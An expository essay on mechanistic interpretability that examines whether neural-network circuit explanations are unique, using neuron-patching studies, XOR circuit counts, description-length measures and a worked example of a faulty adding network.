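In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found a smoother curve for neurons. Three small language models correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King* that requires working out that the main character is Simba. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" changed the answer to "Simba". Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of these neurons, and the smallest that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. The effect grew gradually with the number of neurons, so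 no subset size stood out.

The curve also depends on how a researcher switches parts off. In another experiment, on questions about capital cities, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero, and the model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because these neurons have nearly the same values for every question. Only the test that uses zeros would count them as important. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites earlier work showing that faithfulness scores depend on such choices as well as on the circuit.

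### Complexity plus the cost of corrections

Counting heads or neurons ignores how hard each one is to describe. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, use the two-part code instead. If N is what the network computes and E is an explanation of it, then

L(N) = L(E) + L(N|E).

The first term is the complexity of the explanation. The second is the number of bits needed to correct the explanation until it matches the network.

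Gauderis and colleagues keep an explanation's complexity separate from its mismatch with the network, rather than minimising their sum as MDL would, because a network contains no measurement noise. They let the user set a tolerance for the mismatch and look for the least complex explanation within it. The tolerance applies to every component that the explanation covers, not just the final output. This rules out empty explanations such as "this component is a mathematical function", which nobody could use to reconstruct the component.

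They concede that the complexity of an explanation is subjective. It depends on the goals, prior beliefs and computing ability of the person who receives it. To get around this, they put an upper bound on it that has two parts:

- the bits needed to describe the network's components and the connections between them, which researchers can calculate;
- the bits needed to relate those components to concepts the person already has, which vary from person to person.

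Splitting a network into simpler components improves the bound only if it saves more bits in the first part than it adds to the second. One can guarantee this by choosing a code that gives short codewords to components people find easy to understand, but this requires knowing which components those are. Gauderis and colleagues also say their measure assumes unlimited computing power, and suggest that Finzi and colleagues' epiplexity may suit human readers better.

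They did not test the method on a trained network. Their one numerical example is an imaginary classifier that takes 64 numbers as input and scores two animals and two colours. Its descriptions use 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each component or connection. Describing the classifier as a single matrix takes 2,096 bits. Describing it as an animal pathway and a colour pathway that share a stage takes 1,824 bits, and removing an unnecessary link between the pathways reduces the total to 1,744.

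The description can be shortened further, to 1,136 bits in total, because the classifier is linear and the two stages of the animal pathway can be multiplied into one matrix. The merged version gives the same scores but doesn't calculate the four intermediate numbers. Whether it is a better explanation depends on whether those numbers matter to the reader.

### Many explanations at one tolerance

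Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether only one explanation of a network passes the usual tests. They chose networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They searched in two directions. Starting from circuits, they ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then found an average of 536 ways to read each part's neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR, or 45,543 in total. Starting from algorithms, they took two formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that matched the steps of each. They tested each match by copying activations between inputs, as He and colleagues did. Both formulas had perfect matches, 159 in total.

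As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match to an algorithm. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline levelled off after four gates.

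None of these explanations leaves any errors, so noise tolerance gives no reason to choose one over another, as with the dictionaries trained from different seeds. The yearly wave and the sum of both waves, in contrast, leave different amounts of noise.

Some of the rivals differ only in name, though. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list four formulas with 12 matches in all. Two of the formulas are:

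1. (A or B) and not (A and B)
2. not ((A and B) or not (A or B))

The matches for both formulas use the same neurons. In each match, one neuron indicates whether both inputs are 1 and another whether at least one is. In the first formula, these neurons represent "not (A and B)" and "A or B". In the second, both labels are negated, giving "A and B" and "not (A or B)". The remaining two formulas are related in the same way, so treating opposite labels as equivalent reduces the 12 matches to six. Méloux and colleagues excluded such relabelling when they interpreted circuits, so the count of 45,543 should not have this problem.

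### Whether description length breaks the ties

Four of the six matches use a formula that computes XOR and then redundantly combines the result with "A or B" again. A rule that prefers short descriptions would reject these four. The other two use the shorter formula but take "A or B" from different neurons, because two neurons in the first layer compute it. These two descriptions are equally long, so the rule would leave both.

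Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments. They doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They did not calculate description lengths in bits. Doing so would probably have ruled out many of the larger circuits, but no rule based on length can distinguish exact duplicates.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves that the computation of a network with two internal nodes, A and B, has no single best explanation. Both nodes copy the input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A, only B, or both reproduces the output perfectly. Preferring smaller circuits rules out the one with both nodes but leaves A and B tied. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no preference that treats the two alike can break the tie.

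Further experiments can distinguish these circuits. If a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Suppose each test sets one node to 0 or 1, with every combination of node, value and input equally likely. A single-node circuit is then wrong in a quarter of the tests, while the circuit with both nodes is always right. Naming any of the four possible circuits (one of which is empty) takes 2 bits, but correcting a single-node circuit takes about 811 bits over 1,000 tests. MDL would therefore select the circuit with both nodes once the data included such interventions. Without them, a preference for small circuits favors a single-node circuit, which is the wrong answer.

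Some competing explanations are harder to choose between. The two matches for the shorter XOR formula had already passed tests in which researchers copied activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also notes that in larger networks, backup pathways may work only in some contexts, so researchers may not know which interventions to try.

The evidence from language models is mixed. He and colleagues found that in each of the five GPT-2 models with different seeds, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed at the 0.9 threshold and no single head did, so the smallest circuit for that task is unique. Yavuz found many more alternatives. The full group of 12 neurons changed the answer to 28 riddles across the three models, and for 17 of these, two groups with no neurons in common could each change it. This was more common when the model was less sure of its original answer.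 But changing one answer is much easier than succeeding on more than 90% of 2,048 pairs of prompts.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that ties between circuits are unavoidable in large models, because the number of possible circuits grows so fast with model size that some with few parts in common must give nearly identical outputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports different but interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Explanation Multiplicity* found that reasonable changes in the analysis also led to different circuits, but these were not interchangeable. Some further test can separate circuits that behave differently, so they are not truly tied.

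Philosophers of science sometimes appeal to explanatory virtues, such as simplicity, when theories fit the evidence equally well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that an explanation should compress but add that it must also help someone understand, which a zip file does not do. They argue that a network's behaviour on a given range of inputs has a single ideal explanation, which consists of the network's internal computations and representations. In the two-node example, this explanation would mention both nodes, since the network uses both.

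Even if a network's computation has a single ideal explanation, it may have several short ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as faithful if its output stays within a set error of the circuit's. By that definition, every circuit is a perfect interpretation of itself, although not a useful one. Several descriptions of the same circuit, at different levels of abstraction, can also be faithful.

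### Whether anyone needs a unique explanation

One reply to these results is that ties between explanations do no harm. If two explanations predict the effects of changing an input or switching off a part, people can use either to control the network. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that once people have chosen which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors, which explanations are best is objective. It says researchers should report all the explanations that tie for best.

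The reply is weaker when an explanation has to cover untested inputs, because explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree on others. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and that some explanations look faithful on the inputs used to find them but fail on others. Yavuz's groups of neurons worked on rephrasings of the same riddle but had much weaker effects on other riddles. Anyone who uses one explanation to certify that a network is safe therefore needs a reason to reject rival explanations that predict something else.

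But this requires only that the surviving explanations agree about the case in question, even if there are several. The XOR network has only four possible inputs if noise is ignored, and every perfect circuit gives the right output for all four, so we can predict the network's answer without choosing among the circuits. The choice matters only when the circuits disagree, such as about what happens when someone removes a particular neuron.

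He and colleagues calculate how much evidence a claim about a network's workings needs. Suppose a researcher accepts a probability α of wrongly asserting the claim. The average number of trials must then be at least

log(1/α) / D*,

where D* is the amount of information per trial that distinguishes the network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. If the two give identical results in every available experiment, D* is zero, and no number of trials can establish the claim.

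One example compares a network whose units feed back into one another with a network that has no feedback. Their outputs are identical, so testing only inputs and outputs can't distinguish them. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials. Some claims don't require a choice between circuits. For example, a researcher can establish that some circuit of at most two heads passes the test even if several do.

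### A network that almost always adds

The difference between tolerances and ties is easier to see in an imaginary network that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 99. It adds correctly except when both numbers are 90 or more. Then it leaves out the leading 1, so for 95 + 97 it gives 92 instead of 192. This error affects 100 of the 10,000 possible inputs.

The table compares three exact descriptions of all 10,000 answers. It assumes that "it adds" takes 50 bits to state and that the exception takes another 60.

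| Description | Bits to state it | Bits for corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of answers | 0 | 76,366 | 76,366 |
| It adds | 50 | 1,584 | 1,634 |
| It adds, but leaves out the leading 1 if both numbers are 90 or more | 110 | 0 | 110 |

MDL selects the description that includes the exception. But someone who accepts wrong predictions for 1% of inputs can use "it adds", the shortest description within that tolerance. The two descriptions do not conflict as long as the tolerance is stated. They compete completely by Petersen's measure, but only in the sense that "it adds" is redundant.

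The description "it adds" is useful for telling this network apart from one that multiplies, or for predicting a typical answer. It is a poor guide for someone who uses the network to prepare invoices, because its predictions can be off by 100. That person should limit the description's largest error rather than how often it is wrong.

The exception can also be too rare for MDL to include. Suppose a shop uses the network, and only one sum in a million involves two numbers of 90 or more. Correcting each of these sums takes about 29 bits, so stating the exception saves bits only after about three such sums have occurred. Until then, the best description of the shop's records treats the fault as noise, even though it is completely predictable.

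If nobody has tested two numbers that are both 90 or more, both descriptions fit all the evidence, and MDL selects the wrong one because it is 60 bits shorter. Testing more small numbers would not distinguish them. A researcher who looked inside the network might still find the part responsible for the fault, even if it had never been active. Bushnaq and colleagues write that one reason to study a network's weights is that its behaviour on new kinds of input is hard to predict.

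A description can predict all 10,000 of the network's answers without settling how the network produces them. One part might block the final carry whenever both numbers are 90 or more, or the network might have memorised 100 wrong answers. The first explanation is shorter, but networks do sometimes memorise answers. Switching parts off could show which explanation is right. Removing a part that blocks the carry would correct all 100 answers, while removing one memorised answer would change only that answer. An engineer would need to know which explanation is right to repair the network, but not to know when it fails.
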